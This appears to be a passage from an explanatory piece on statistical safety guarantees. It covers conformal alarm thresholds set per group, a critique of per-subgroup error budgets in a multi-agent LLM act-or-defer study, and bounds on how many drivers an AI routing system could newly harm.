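These are worst-case figures for events of any frequency, so they probably overstate the number of samples needed for events as rare as crashes. For statistics more complicated than an average, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of samples of order 1/ε^(k+2), plus a term for the number of subgroups, where *k* depends on the statistic.

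### Guarantees set group by group

Some statistical guarantees, such as those from *conformal prediction*, hold without a model of the risks. Suppose a company wants an alarm that sounds when a van brakes unusually hard, but on no more than 1 journey in 100. It can record 99 journeys and set the alarm just above the hardest braking among them. If the next journey is exchangeable with those 99, each of the 100 journeys is equally likely to have the hardest braking, so the probability that the next one sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 100.

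The guarantee averages over all journeys. If 10% of journeys are in the city, all the alarms could occur there, and 1 city journey in 10 would trigger one. The company can prevent this by recording 99 city journeys and setting a separate alarm level for them. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need 9,999 recorded journeys in each group. This is about a third of the 30,000 needed for a cap, because the guarantee also averages over which journeys happened to be recorded.

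Setting a separate alarm level for each group makes vans exceed it equally often in every group, but it does not make them brake equally hard. If vans brake much harder in the city, the city's alarm level will be higher. A guarantee that adapts to each group can therefore accept worse behaviour in some groups than in others.

An experiment with language models had this problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions and discuss them for up to four rounds. After each round, a rule found up to 512 earlier discussions with similar levels of agreement and calculated how often the models' joint answer had been right. It then subtracted a margin for chance and another for differences between the discussions. If the result was high enough, the system acted on the answer.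 Otherwise the discussion continued or, after the fourth round, the system passed the question to a person.

The rule aims to keep the share of questions on which the system acts wrongly below a budget. The guarantee depends on assumptions that Wang and colleagues could test but not prove. They set the budget as a multiple of the models' error rate, which came to 38% for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in eight subjects, and 33% for BBH, a set of ten reasoning tasks. The system acted on 71% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 84% of the BBH questions, and it acted wrongly on only 4.4% and 3.0% of all questions in each set, respectively.

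Wang and colleagues then kept each benchmark's multiple but recalculated the budget from each subgroup's own error rate. Seven of the 18 subgroups used between 8% and 14% of their budgets, and in another seven the system passed every question to a person. The other four used 24% to 28%:

| Subgroup | Budget for wrong actions | Questions acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
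|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 80% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 20% |
| Geometric shapes | 72% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 19% |
| Film recommendations | 97% | 100% | 72.6% | 27% |
| Translation errors | 119% | 100% | 71.4% | 29% |

No subgroup exceeded its budget, but this is weak reassurance because even a system that was always wrong would stay within a budget of 119%. Weighted by task size, the figures for the ten reasoning tasks imply wrong actions on about 8% of questions, compared with 3.0% under a single budget.

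Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the subjects themselves, where they say agreement between models is a less reliable sign of correctness. But in another of their checks, the answers the system had acted on were at least 91.5% accurate in every subgroup. That check apparently used a single budget for each benchmark. If so, the main cause of the poor results was probably the larger budgets for harder subjects, and one fixed budget would have protected the law questions better. The evidence is limited to two multiple-choice benchmarks, and some of the subgroups had only 146 to 250 questions.

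They also prove a version of the guarantee for separate groups, which compares each question only with earlier ones from its own group. As printed, the theorem bounds the share of all questions that are both in the group and acted on wrongly, which already can't exceed 5% for a group with 5% of the questions. The proof also supports a more useful bound on the share of the group's own questions that are acted on wrongly.

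This version needs much more data. Under their design, a subject with 1,000 questions has about 400 available for comparison, so the rule could use at most 256 similar discussions. With eight subjects, the margin for chance alone would then be about 12.6 percentage points. At an overall budget of 15%, the system acts only if accuracy minus the margin is at least 90%. It would therefore pass every question to a person, even if all 256 earlier answers were right.

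### People who would otherwise have been safe

Somebody might want a guarantee for each person, that the system will not harm anyone who would have been safe without it. Suppose a company runs a randomised trial for a year. Of the drivers who follow human planners' routes, 6% have a crash, against 3.9% of those who follow the AI system's routes. The system prevents crashes overall, but it may also cause some, by sending a driver down a road that a human planner would have avoided. The trial can't show how many, because each driver follows only one kind of route. All the following possibilities fit its results:

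| Would crash either way | Would crash only with human planners | Would crash only with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 0.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 0% | 6% | 3.9% |

The last column is the share of people *newly harmed*. Its limits have a short derivation. Let h₀ be the share harmed without the system, h₁ the share harmed with it, and *b* the share newly harmed:

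1. The newly harmed are among those harmed with the system, so b ≤ h₁. They would also have been safe without it, so b ≤ 1 − h₀.
2. The rest of those harmed with the system, h₁ − b, would have been harmed either way, so h₁ − b ≤ h₀ and b ≥ h₁ − h₀.
3. Hence *b* is at least the larger of 0 and h₁ − h₀, and at most the smaller of h₁ and 1 − h₀.

For the trial, this gives a range from 0 to 3.9%. A larger trial would measure the 6% and the 3.9% more precisely but would not narrow the range.

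Data on subgroups can narrow the range for the share of drivers who are newly harmed. Suppose half of the drivers are experienced, and their crash rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the rate for new drivers rises from 2% to 5.8%. The overall rates are still 6% and 3.9%. But at least 3.8% of new drivers must be newly harmed, which is 1.9% of all drivers, so the range shrinks to between 1.9% and 3.9%. The upper limit stays at 3.9% because it would fall only if the two crash rates in some subgroup added up to more than 100%.

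People disagree about whether a safety specification should count this kind of harm. A driver who crashed because of the system's choice of road seems to have a complaint that a driver who would have crashed anyway does not, and many people think it is worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one. But almost any change of routes changes who crashes. Suppose the AI system cut every driver's risk from 6% to 3.9%, and crashes under the two arrangements were statistically independent. Every driver would have a good reason to prefer the system, yet 3.7% of them would be newly harmed. A rule against newly harming anybody would forbid the switch, and it would also forbid switching back, since returning to human planners would newly harm at least 2.1% of drivers.

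A bound can limit how much the system raises the risk of people identifiable in advance, such as new drivers. Such a bound avoids these problems, and a company can test whether the system meets it. It still wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the crashes the system causes among drivers whose overall risk it lowered.

A verifier could check a cap on how many drivers the system newly harms by using a world model that allows every possibility consistent with the trial. The verifier would then have to assume the worst case, in which everyone harmed with the system would otherwise have been safe. To prove from the trial's overall rates that the system newly harms at most 1% of drivers, the company would have to bring the crash rate with the system down to 1%.
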